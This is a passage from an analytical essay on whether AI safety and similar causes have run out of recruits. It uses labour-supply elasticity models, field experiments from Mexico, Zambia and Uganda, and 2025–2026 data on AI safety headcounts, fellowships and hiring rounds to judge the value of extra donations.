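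Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or ones the institute had not answered clearly. Karnofsky had a positive impression of Muehlhauser and Helm, who had both joined in September 2011, and expected some improvement. The two hires had therefore already made the institute a somewhat better prospect for donors. It had been short of capable managers as well as researchers.

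### The comparison with Oxford

Donors who worried about the same risks could give to the Future of Humanity Institute instead. Multifoliaterose's first impression was that the Oxford institute was highly credible but probably had no room for more funding. Shulman disagreed, and his opinion carries some weight because he was working with the other institute. He said the Oxford institute could have filled more posts with more money, and estimated that a two-year research post cost about $200,000.

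Shulman did not expect the new researchers to be as productive as Bostrom, partly because it is hard to get academics to change subjects. Some earlier hires had done essentially nothing on existential risk. He guessed that two or three hires would yield one researcher as useful as Ord or Anders Sandberg, another member of the institute. At that rate, finding one such person would cost $400,000 to $600,000 over the first two years. Keeping that person would cost less, because Shulman expected the weaker hires to be more likely to leave.

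Bostrom blamed much of the less relevant work on a shortage of unrestricted money, which forced his staff to compete for academic grants and then do what the grants required. A donation could therefore improve the work of people the institute already employed. He also said that when hiring, he had to choose between a weaker researcher with a long record in the area and a slightly stronger one who might drift into something irrelevant.

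The Oxford institute's returns were diminishing, but it had not run out of recruits. Stuart Armstrong, one of its researchers, later said that it received far more high-quality applications than it had places. When asked who the institute would hire with more money, he named Nick Beckstead. Beckstead was a research fellow there by April 2014, the date of a call about the institute's room for more funding (Open Philanthropy, 2014). By naming someone it wanted to hire, the institute had passed the test that a LessWrong reader had proposed for its American counterpart.

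### What exactly might have run out?

The word "saturation" can describe three situations, and each calls for a different response.

| Who has run out | What this would have meant in 2010 | What might still help |
|---|---|---|
| Likely recruits in one community | Most LessWrong readers who would ever join had joined | Taking the same message to another community |
| People who respond to one organisation's appeal | The Singularity Institute's message and reputation would win over few more people anywhere | A different message, or a different organisation |
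| Everyone whom anyone could persuade | No organisation could recruit many more people, whatever it said | Paying and supporting existing recruits, or waiting for circumstances to change |

Multifoliaterose's claim was mainly about the institute's appeal. He referred to the institute "as presently constituted" and wanted it to put more effort into public relations and academic contacts, which would have been pointless if nobody else could be persuaded.

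AI safety has grown since then, which shows that plenty of people could still be persuaded. In 2011 Tallinn knew of between two and five research groups that took safety seriously. METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and MATS were all founded later. A commenter on multifoliaterose's August post correctly predicted that the shortage of people who understood the problem would be visibly less severe within ten years.

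Growth on this scale could have happened even if the institute had already recruited most of the people it could reach on LessWrong or persuade with its 2010 appeal. If most newcomers arrived through universities, AI companies and newer organisations, the original audience may have had few potential recruits left. Checking this would require knowing how many of LessWrong's 2010 readers later joined the field, and how many of those joined because of the institute. The institute's appeal also changed. Commenters in 2010 complained that academics confused it with Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for a two-month course. People it recruited after changing its name in 2013 were responding to a somewhat different organisation.

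AI itself has changed far more. Someone who dismissed the subject in 2010 might take it seriously after using a modern AI system, even if the charities' message had stayed the same. The talent pool can therefore grow for reasons unrelated to donations, and a mission that has run out of likely recruits one year may find many more a few years later.

The same distinctions apply to Smile Train's shortage of surgeons. In a country such as Somalia or Haiti, it might already have been paying every local surgeon who could do the operation, so money for more operations there would have achieved little. Smile Train usually paid local hospitals, and it might also have reached most of the surgeons that method suited, while other charities found American surgeons willing to fly abroad. Other people could still have learned to repair clefts. A donor who heard only that surgeons were scarce could not have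 known whether to pay for operations in another country, support a charity that recruited surgeons differently, or fund a training course.

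## How does a shortage of people lower the value of the next dollar?

Even when a cause has already reached most of the people drawn to it, organisations can usually attract a few more by paying better. Some sympathisers have stayed in other jobs because they could not afford the drop in salary, and some people without a special interest in the cause would do the work for an ordinary professional wage. How much an extra donation achieves then depends on how strongly people respond to pay. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage rise in the number of people willing to work when pay rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity is 1 if that rise attracts 1 per cent more people, and 0 if it attracts nobody.

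### The cost of one more worker

Suppose a field employs 100 people at $100,000 a year each, and the elasticity is 1. The field has to raise pay by 1 per cent, to $101,000, to attract a 101st worker. It pays the newcomer $101,000 and gives each of the other 100 workers an extra $1,000, which adds another $100,000. Hiring the 101st worker therefore costs $201,000 a year, about twice the new salary.

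The general result follows from two equations. Let B be the field's budget, L the number of workers, w the wage and e the elasticity. Let k stand for the size of the talent pool, so that a larger k means more people willing to work at any given wage. Then:

L = k × w^e

B = w × L

Substituting the first equation into the second gives B = k × w^(1+e). The wage is therefore (B ÷ k)^(1/(1+e)), and putting that wage back into the first equation gives:

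L = k^(1/(1+e)) × B^(e/(1+e))

If the pool stays the same size, the number of workers is proportional to the budget raised to the power e/(1+e). The slope of such a curve is the power times the average, as with the x^0.3 curve that the Centre for Effective Altruism built on Karnofsky's guess. So the next dollar pays for e/(1+e) times as many workers as the average dollar.

| Elasticity (e) | Extra workers if the budget doubles | Rise in pay | Workers per dollar at the margin, as a share of the average |
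|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 33% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | none | 100% |

When the elasticity is 0, all the extra money goes to people who already work in the field, and they do no more work than before. An elasticity of about 0.43 would reproduce the x^0.3 curve if every worker did equal good.

The formula also gives the effect of a larger talent pool on the size of the workforce. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the pool while the budget stays the same adds 41 per cent more workers, exactly as many as doubling the budget would. If the elasticity is 3, doubling the pool adds only 19 per cent, and if it is 0, doubling the pool doubles the workforce. So the less people respond to pay, the more a donor can gain from field-building, although the formula leaves out the cost of enlarging the pool.

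### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that everyone earns the same wage. If the field could instead pay each newcomer the lowest salary that would attract them, without raising anyone else's pay, a second $10 million would pay for 73 extra workers in the example instead of 41. This probably works better for a few specialists than for a whole staff, because colleagues who learn that a newcomer earns far more for the same job may ask for a rise or leave. If employers had paid everyone their personal minimum from the start, they would have more workers for the same money, but the next dollar would still pay for only e/(1+e) as many workers as the average dollar, because the early recruits would have accepted lower salaries.

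The calculation also assumes that the field spends money only on salaries. Suppose each worker needs another $100,000 a year for an office, travel and equipment, at prices that do not rise as the field hires more people. The average worker then costs $200,000 and the 101st costs $301,000, so the next dollar buys about two-thirds as many workers as the average dollar, up from half. The shortage of people matters even less if money can buy a substitute for them, such as computing power or the labour of AI systems.

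A further assumption is that employers already hire every suitable person who would accept the going wage. An organisation that turns away good applicants for lack of money could use new donations to hire them without raising anyone's pay. Until it has hired them all, its next dollar buys as much as its average one. The Future of Humanity Institute seems to have been in this position when it had far more high-quality applications than places. A long list of applicants is weaker evidence of this position if nobody has checked how many could do the job.

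The elasticity also differs from job to job. A small field can hire accountants and programmers without affecting what they earn elsewhere, so their supply to the field is almost unlimited. But however much the field pays, it may find hardly any more people who understand its central problem and want to work on it. Elasticities tend to rise over time, because people need years to train for specialised work.

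### Estimates of the elasticity

Governments that fund research have faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) noted that most research and development spending goes on salaries, and that the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. Using American survey data on wages, he found that pay rose significantly when the government spent more, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on his findings, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such rise. This makes a general boom in technical pay a less likely explanation.

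Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because part of the money only raises wages. If they are 50 per cent too high, the true effect is two-thirds of the estimate. Public money still bought more research, but a good deal less than one would expect from the budget.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised American policy on similar grounds. The government had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether the education system could produce more of them. Romer thought the way universities were organised limited their response to this demand. In the formula's terms, the government had raised B but done too little about k.

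Neither argument includes a measurement of how many more people will take a job when one employer pays more. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, measured this in an experiment in Mexico. In 2011 the federal government wanted to hire 350 people to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities, many of them troubled by drug gangs. It advertised the jobs at 106 sites, offering 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) at 65 sites chosen at random and 3,750 pesos at the other 41.

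The higher wage attracted about 26 per cent more applicants per site, although that difference could be due to chance. It also raised the share of selected candidates who took the job from 43 to 58 per cent, a 35 per cent increase. Multiplying the two effects gives 1.263 × 1.352 = 1.71, so a wage one-third higher could fill about 71 per cent more posts. Dividing 71 by 33 gives an elasticity of about 2.15. If the rise in applications was due only to chance, the elasticity is about 1.1.

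The programme telephoned candidates three or four weeks after a screening exam, and most of the difference in acceptances arose because it reached more of those promised the higher wage. Higher pay also made up for an inconvenient location. Among candidates the programme reached, about 80 per cent accepted a post less than 100 kilometres from home at either wage. For posts more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance fell to 25 per cent at the lower wage but stayed near 80 per cent at the higher one.

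The programme later departed from the formula's assumption that everyone is paid the same wage. It called back people who had refused 3,750 pesos and offered them 5,000, and some accepted.

Earlier estimates for single employers vary widely. The table shows the value of the next dollar implied by each of the earlier estimates that Dal Bó and colleagues cite, and by their own.

| Workers | Elasticity | Workers per dollar at the margin, as a share of the average |
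|---|---|---|
| Staff at American veterans' hospitals | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 17% |
| Norwegian teachers | 1.4 | 58% |
| Mexican community development agents | 2.15 | 68% |
| Nurses at individual American hospitals, in the long run | 3.86 | 79% |

These numbers are probably too high for a whole field. One hospital can raise its pay and recruit nurses from another, but hospitals as a group have to find people who are not already nursing. Dal Bó and colleagues also warn that their estimate is for the short run and may fall once rival employers raise wages. Few of their applicants had jobs (only about 10 per cent of those at the low-wage sites), whereas people who could do AI safety research often have well-paid alternatives. The Mexican figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of them a given pay rise would attract.

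### Are later recruits worse?

A field that hires its best candidates first gets less from the people it hires later. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and the newest recruits do 60 per cent as much good as the average worker. The next dollar then buys half as many workers as the average dollar, so it does 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent as much good. Together, these two moderate effects make returns fall as steeply as on the x^0.3 curve.

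Later recruits are not always worse, however. If employers are bad at recognising the best candidates, early recruits will not be much better than later ones. Better pay can also attract able people who would have ignored a lower offer. In Mexico, applicants at the higher-wage sites had earned about 22 per cent more in their previous jobs and scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on a reasoning test.

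Charities often fear that such people will care less about the work. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, explain that workers who share an employer's mission need less financial reward to work hard, so matching them with the right organisation makes it more efficient. But this matching can also entrench bureaucratic conservatism. An organisation whose staff joined because they like its present message may be reluctant to change it, even if a different message would attract more recruits.

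Shared commitment can also make returns fall abruptly. Suppose 50 people believe in a charity's mission and would work for $80,000 a year, while anyone else with the same skills wants $100,000. The charity can employ all 50 believers for $4 million. If it has to pay everyone equally, employing 51 people costs $5.1 million, so the 51st worker adds $1.1 million. Each worker after that adds only $100,000. An extra $1 million would therefore pay for no new staff, while an extra $2.1 million would pay for 11. The charity could still use a large donation after running out of believers, provided outsiders did the job equally well.

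The Mexican experiment offers some reassurance about outsiders' motives. Applicants at the higher-wage sites scored slightly better on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. Other measures were mixed. For example, those applicants cooperated more in a hypothetical game about sharing money, but about 51 per cent had done charity work in the past year, compared with 61 per cent at the lower-wage sites. Dal Bó and colleagues measured people when they applied and did not observe how well they later did the job.

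*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits to a new civil-service post that Zambia's government created in 2010 for health workers in remote communities. In 24 randomly chosen districts, recruitment posters promoted the job as a step towards a career as a nurse or clinical officer. In the other 24, they invited people to serve their community. The job and the required qualifications were the same everywhere. After hiring, all the recruits learned about the same career opportunities and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied.

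The career posters did not increase the number of applicants, but the applicants they attracted had better exam results. These applicants were also somewhat less public-spirited on average, although that difference could have been chance, and there was no such difference among the best-qualified applicants. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that very able people can usually earn more elsewhere, so they apply for a modest health job only if they care about helping people. Since the selection panels favoured the best-qualified candidates, the career posters brought in abler recruits who were just as committed.

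Those recruits made 29 per cent more household visits and organised twice as many community meetings. In the areas where they worked, about 16 per cent of children under five were underweight, compared with 21 per cent in the other areas, a reduction of a quarter. The estimate for children's weight is fairly uncertain, but the workers' reports, clinic records and a separate household survey all showed better results where the career posters were used. All the recruits earned the same wage, because paying them differently was politically impossible, so better advertising improved the workforce without a larger salary budget.

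An earlier experiment in Uganda by the economist Erika Deserranno was less encouraging. Ashraf and colleagues report that public-spirited people were less likely to apply for a job combining health work with selling when they expected it to pay more. Higher pay may do more harm when it makes a charitable job look commercial.

Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to apply in other settings where people know that the job helps others, employers can identify ability, and ability is better paid outside the job than in it. AI companies pay highly for ability, so safety organisations that recruit from the same pool probably meet the last condition. They may find it harder to identify ability, since it is hard to tell from an application who will make progress on an unsolved problem. People who join to advance their careers may also soon move on. This did little harm in Zambia, because there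 were more than seven applicants for each post and few health workers left for further training. A small research group could have more trouble replacing someone.

### Supervision

Junior staff may achieve little if nobody has time to guide them. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, and a junior without a supervisor produces nothing useful. The number of productive juniors is then the smaller of the number employed and four times the number of seniors.

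If each senior can supervise four juniors, a group with three seniors and ten juniors has room for two more juniors, or $200,000 at $100,000 each. To grow further, it has to hire another senior, perhaps for $250,000, and four more juniors. Those five hires cost $650,000, or $162,500 per junior, ignoring the senior's own research. If no suitable senior will come at any price, the group's room for more funding stays at $200,000, however many good juniors apply. The elasticity for juniors may be high and the elasticity for seniors close to zero, so an average of the two would badly mislead a donor.

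In practice, supervisors can usually take on one more person, but they get less of their own work done. If a senior researcher would produce 10 units of good a year alone and loses 2 for each junior she supervises, hiring a junior who produces 3 adds only 1 unit overall. Open Philanthropy had this kind of doubt about how much guidance Bostrom could give junior researchers.

Supervision can also produce more supervisors. If six of the group's twelve juniors are ready to supervise after four years, the group will have nine seniors and be able to supervise 36 juniors. A donor who counts only this year's research will undervalue the juniors, because part of the money spent on them increases the group's capacity to absorb funding later.

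### When one organisation's hire is another's loss

When an organisation grows by recruiting people from others in the same field, its own accounts overstate what a donation has added to the field. In the earlier example of a field with 100 workers and an elasticity of 1, suppose that organisations A and B employ 50 each. A donor gives A another $2 million, which raises the field's total budget to $12 million and the wage to about $109,500.

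| | Workers before | Workers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 50 | 63.9 | +13.9 |
| Organisation B | 50 | 45.6 | −4.4 |
| Whole field | 100 | 109.5 | +9.5 |

Nearly a third of A's growth is offset by losses at B, which can afford fewer people at the new wage. Suppose the donor wants at least six extra workers for each $1 million. A's own figures show a gain of about seven, so A appears to have room for the gift. But the whole field gains fewer than five, so the gift doesn't meet the donor's requirement. The offset is proportionally larger for a small organisation. A new group in this field that received $200,000 would hire about two people, and the resulting rise in pay would leave the other organisations with about one fewer.

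Goolsbee argued that American government research spending raised wages even at companies that received no public money. A computer manufacturer, for instance, had to pay more for electrical engineers because the government was also paying for them.

Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, observed displacement much more directly. They studied a large foreign charity that sent paid health workers into randomly chosen villages in rural Uganda. About half of the villages in the study already had an unpaid government health worker. When the charity entered one of these villages, it hired that worker roughly half the time and someone else otherwise.

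The charity recruited one health worker in each village, but villages that already had one gained, on average, only one more for every two villages. Counting recruits would therefore overstate the gain. Even the corrected figure overstates the benefit, because the charity's arrival reduced the total healthcare that households in those villages received. Volunteers who switched to the charity seem to have put less effort into health because it paid commission on products such as soap and cooking oil.

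In villages without a government health worker, the charity improved healthcare. But more schools closed and fewer children attended, which suggests that the charity was hiring teachers part-time. Someone who examined only health workers would have missed the harm to schooling.

*The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the harm occurred where skilled workers were scarce. Where they were more plentiful, the charity hired a second person and added to the government's service. The same programme could therefore help one village and harm another, depending on whether another skilled worker was available.

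Displacement between research groups is usually less damaging than this. A researcher may move because her work will be more useful at the new organisation, and the old one saves her salary. If she produces 10 units of useful work a year in the new post and produced 8 in the old one, the field gains 2 units a year even if nobody replaces her. It gains more if her former employer finds a good use for the money. The hiring organisation would report a gain of 10 units in either case.

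### What would the organisation buy next?

Donors rarely know the elasticity, but they can ask what an organisation would buy next and whether it is scarce. If the organisation would hire two good applicants at its current pay who would otherwise leave the field, the next dollar may do nearly as much good as the average one. If it would raise salaries to compete with similar groups, much of the gift will go to people already doing the work. A pay rise can still be worth funding if it keeps a researcher who was about to leave the field.

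Asking the same question can reveal a better use for the money. A group with plenty of junior staff and too few supervisors might achieve more by hiring an experienced researcher, or by paying someone to run the office so that its current senior staff have time to supervise.

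## Has AI safety run out of willing recruits?

AI safety organisations often say they can't find the people they need, and posts in the field stay empty for months, yet these organisations reject nearly everyone who applies. One received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study from 2026. Another routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a hiring round who looked qualified to advance.

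AI safety employers get hundreds of applicants at a time, so their trouble filling posts can't simply be due to a shortage of willing people. If the field had already reached most of its likely recruits, few new people would apply. Employers and applicants disagree about how many of these applicants can do the work.

### How many people work on AI safety?

According to a public count in September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and related subjects. The compiler listed about 115 organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. The same person had earlier estimated about 400 for 2022. In May 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's appeal for grantmakers, extended the trend to about 1,400, which is consistent with the growth of about 40 per cent a year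 between the two estimates.

The 2025 count has errors in both directions. It counts Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but someone who works there would have said about 18. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety but don't call it that. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, thought 1,400 was too low, partly because the count had missed academics and staff at AI companies.

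The growth rate is also doubtful. Non-technical organisations founded before 2022 had about 250 staff between them in the 2025 count, but the estimate for the whole non-technical field in 2022 was 100. Either those organisations grew very fast or the earlier estimate missed some of them.

Safety staff at AI companies are especially hard to count because people disagree about who qualifies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 at four companies, about 200 of them at OpenAI. The September count had found 25 at OpenAI. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff in the six months between the counts, but most of the difference probably comes from different definitions of safety work. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, was concerned with ordinary errors and effects on mental health as well as catastrophe.

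The field is much smaller if defined narrowly. *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works on alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems do what people intend. One commenter thought this was a significant overstatement, but still estimated that probably a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". Estimates of the field's size in 2026 range from a few hundred people to well over a thousand, depending on what they include.

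### Fellowships

Many newcomers enter through fellowships such as the one MATS runs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing published on hiring in the field over roughly the previous three years, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than Abramovitch thought worked in the whole field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. These rates come from the reviewer's own research, which was unpublished at the time, but other figures are similar. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts around 3 per cent and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent.

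These rates make it look harder to get in than it is, because people can apply to several programmes. At an acceptance rate of 3 per cent, 2,250 fellowships would mean 75,000 applications. If each person applied to five programmes and nobody took two places, those applications would have come from only 15,000 people, 15 per cent of whom became fellows. Nobody seems to have published the number of different people who apply in a year, which would be a much better measure of the supply.

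MATS accepted 33 per cent of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) describes its summer 2026 round in unusual detail.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Could apply to individual mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Reached a test or interview | 519 | 65% |
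| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 36% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |

The largest cut removed 1,187 people, based on a language model's grading of each application before any mentor had looked at one. On the main research track, the grade depended mostly on research experience and technical skill. Mentors then ranked 189 of the remaining 804 applicants. MATS offered places to 126 of those ranked and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

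Mentors had ranked 63 people whom MATS could not immediately place, far fewer than the 2,077 who received no offer. This supports employers who say they can use few of the many people who apply. But MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and a mentor with room for one or two fellows has little reason to rank a tenth candidate. Many of the other 615 might have done well if a supervisor had been available.

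Despite this competition, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The reviewer suggests that some policy programmes may have trouble finding applicants who meet the basic requirements. Programmes may also miss good people, because even the best ways of assessing candidates predict performance only moderately well and reviewers have little time for each application. Employers also seem to have little time. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* gave a figure of 30 seconds per CV, and the study cites an article that mentions about five minutes per candidate.

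People who would rather run projects than do research have far fewer ways to enter the field. About seven fellowships are for them, with around 300 fellows expected in 2026, or roughly one for every seven or eight research fellows. Employers report that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. These figures were gathered by people launching a programme for such staff, who had a reason to stress the shortage. The requirements included commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of the field, which a capable manager from elsewhere would rarely have.

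### The shortage of supervisors

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 people about hiring, mostly founders, hiring managers and team leaders at AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, safety businesses, government bodies and funders. He found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major obstacle at technical organisations, even where there was money to employ more juniors.

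Organisations in this position look for people who need little guidance, but most newcomers need a lot. The applicants they reject may be capable of useful work under supervision, so a low acceptance rate is weak evidence that the applicants are bad.

Hiring mistakes are also more harmful when supervisors are scarce, because a struggling recruit takes up time that could have gone to someone better. Employers therefore prefer candidates whom they or a trusted colleague have worked with. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This preference is sensible for each employer but unfortunate for the field, because an outsider needs a reference from a known AI safety researcher, and the usual way to work with one is to win a fellowship place.

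Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted longer fellowships, because three months is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce little research. Both ideas would give employers better information about candidates, which would not help much if employers were already sure that the people they now reject could not do the work.

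Supervision was not the limit everywhere. Some large organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal rules about headcount prevented it.

Interviewees expected automation to make junior posts scarcer. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and can correct it, while juniors often accept it and leave someone else to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for technical tasks and more who could choose research directions and judge the results. When interviewed, most technical employers still preferred researchers who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda, but most also expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

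If they are right, the field could have both too many applicants for junior posts and a worse shortage of senior staff. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar predictions from 2024 had held up, Teichman replied that he had not formally checked, but his impression was that they had been right about the direction of change.

The interviews have other limits. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, spoke to fewer people about policy than about technical work, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. It was also asking for donations to train researchers in the same report, though a shortage of supervisors is not an especially convenient finding for an organisation that mostly trains newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but, as its author points out, it draws heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, so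 it is not independent confirmation.

### Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring round

In his May 2026 appeal for grantmakers, Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because of "insufficient applications". In late June a commenter posted the email that Coefficient Giving had sent to rejected applicants. In it, Coefficient Giving said it had received more than 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. There may have been more applicants for these jobs than people working in the entire field, by Abramovitch's estimate.

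Coefficient Giving may have extended the deadline because it was short of applicants with a real chance. That is a simpler explanation than an anonymous commenter's suspicion that it wanted its acceptance rate to look more exclusive. If one in 200 applicants meets the bar, 1,500 applications yield seven or eight hires, and hiring more requires more applications. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than it planned. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, one of its technical grantmakers recalls being the only candidate left when the offer came. When the piece was written, the grantmaker's team hoped to hire three or four more people but doubted that enough candidates would meet its bar.

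Critics replied that Coefficient Giving chooses how high to set its hiring bar. One asked why it did not make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser said that it sometimes does, but that many hiring rounds end with too few candidates who seem a good enough fit for the role after a limited assessment. He added that managers' time is scarce. Other commenters found this hard to reconcile with his claim that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unused for a year. One said that if managers' time is the constraint, Coefficient Giving should hire more managers.

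Both sides could be right about the applicants, because no test identifies good candidates reliably. Suppose 30 of the 1,500 would be good at the job. A lenient test might pass 20 of them, along with about 15 of the other 1,470. A strict test might pass only 10 of them, along with one or two of the others.

| | Good hires | Poor hires | Net value if a poor hire does as much harm as a good one does good | Net value if a poor hire does a quarter as much harm |
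|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 20 | 15 | 5 | about 16 |
| Strict test | 10 | 1 | 9 | about 10 |

The strict employer turns away 20 people who would have done the job well, and they are right to complain. Whether the employer is also making a mistake depends on how much damage a poor hire does. A poor grantmaker could fund something harmful or take up a manager's time for months. But an employer that can spot a poor hire early and let them go should probably be more lenient.

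Peter Slattery, another commenter, suggested that people could start by making small grants or working part-time, and take on larger budgets if they did well, which would limit the harm from mistakes. Coefficient Giving could settle part of the dispute by giving some of its narrowly rejected applicants a small budget and seeing how they managed, though someone would still need to supervise them.

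Coefficient Giving does not require long experience. Muehlhauser named four people whom it had hired around the end of their studies and who had moved a lot of money within 18 months, although a later commenter noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. It also recruits beyond the people it knows. Its *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* describes two full-time staff who look for applicants from a wider range of backgrounds, and recruiting visits to conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India. According to the rejection email, the qualities successful applicants shared included previous exposure to AI safety or a neighbouring field, good proposals for projects to fund, and clear reasoning on a short assignment. An able outsider could show clear reasoning fairly quickly, but exposure to the field takes longer.

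### Has everyone heard the appeal?

In 2010, multifoliaterose suggested that the Singularity Institute had reached nearly everyone its message would attract, but nobody had tried to count those people. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022) later came close to doing so for effective altruism (EA), the movement in which much of AI safety originated. It surveyed 938 students at New York University. After reading a short introduction to EA, 8.8 per cent were extremely sympathetic, and only 14.5 per cent of those had known about the movement beforehand.

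That is a long way from saturation, though the students most likely to act may have been easier to reach. About two-thirds of the very sympathetic students (55 people) could imagine changing career to do more good. Of those 55, 12 (22 per cent) already knew about effective altruism. The other 43 were nearly 5 per cent of all the students surveyed. Most would probably never change career, since saying they might is much easier than doing it. The figures also come from one selective university in 2022 and concern effective altruism in general, so they give only a rough idea of how many people would work on AI safety.

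Awareness among the American public is lower still. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that about 1 per cent of the public knew of effective altruism, and that almost everyone else reacted positively or neutrally to its core ideas. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, 1.3 per cent said they had heard of 80,000 Hours, which has sent many people towards AI safety. Even that figure is probably too high, because some people claim to recognise names they have never heard. However, awareness of effective altruism was highest among educated people and those aged 25 to 44, so more of the likely recruits have heard of it than the averages suggest. Awareness was lower among Republicans than among Democrats, which may matter for policy work, though the later survey found little political polarisation over AI risk itself.

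A former Google employee tested the demand more directly on 22 May 2026 by posting an appeal on LinkedIn to technology workers who had lost their jobs. According to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, 27 people called within 24 hours. With a small grant for advertising, the post was shown 118,000 times over 12 days. One person with a little money could evidently still find interested newcomers. Finding jobs for them is harder. A commenter on *A plea to the laid-off from an ex-Googler* reported that their organisation had recently had a large number of qualified candidates and had turned good people down.

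Experienced organisers are another group the field may have overlooked. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* states that almost no pools of people outside AI safety have field-building experience, except perhaps community organisers in effective altruism. A commenter called this astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is about 130 years old and has chapters in every state, and labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements have decades of similar experience. The commenter estimated that tens of thousands of people do such work and suggested that AI safety organisations were either looking in the wrong places or content with the people they had.

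The reviewer replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely mention field-building. This plausibly explains why a small organisation might not come across them, but a recruiter could find them, for example by looking up who runs Sierra Club chapters.

The reviewer's better argument is that even a junior field-builder has to know the organisations, people and disputes in AI safety. gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, also attributes some early rejections of well-qualified people to a lack of "context". Estimates of how long this takes to learn vary considerably. The reviewer, who had moved into AI safety from organising in effective altruism, found the road "long and bumpy" and had six months of full-time support. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing*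 thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most non-research roles in weeks, but that professional judgement and outside relationships take years to develop. If they are right, employers who reject experienced outsiders for lacking context are selecting for what is easier to teach.

Employers may also be screening for membership of a community. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side said they judge candidates' values partly by familiarity with the community, including its events, programmes and vocabulary. Some of the experienced applicants had clearly tried to join, including one who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. But most of the 18 professionals in the study came forward in response to an earlier article about the same problem, so they are probably more frustrated than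 average. Hiring managers also had reasons for caution. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operational records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

### Which roles are short of people?

For junior technical researchers, the answer is fairly clear. Far more people want these posts than the field can supervise, and university groups and fellowships keep producing more. An extra donation to advertise them would mostly lengthen the queue, although it might also turn up a few exceptional people. (How many fellows stay in the field is a separate question.)

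Senior researchers are scarce within AI safety, but the field has only just begun to look for them elsewhere. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very senior engineers (Anthropic, 2026). It pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which few charities could match, and does not require a background in machine learning. Anthropic reasons that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as AI models improve, and that senior people from other sciences often have these skills already. The residencies last from six weeks to six months, so Anthropic apparently expects such people to learn the other skills they need fairly quickly.

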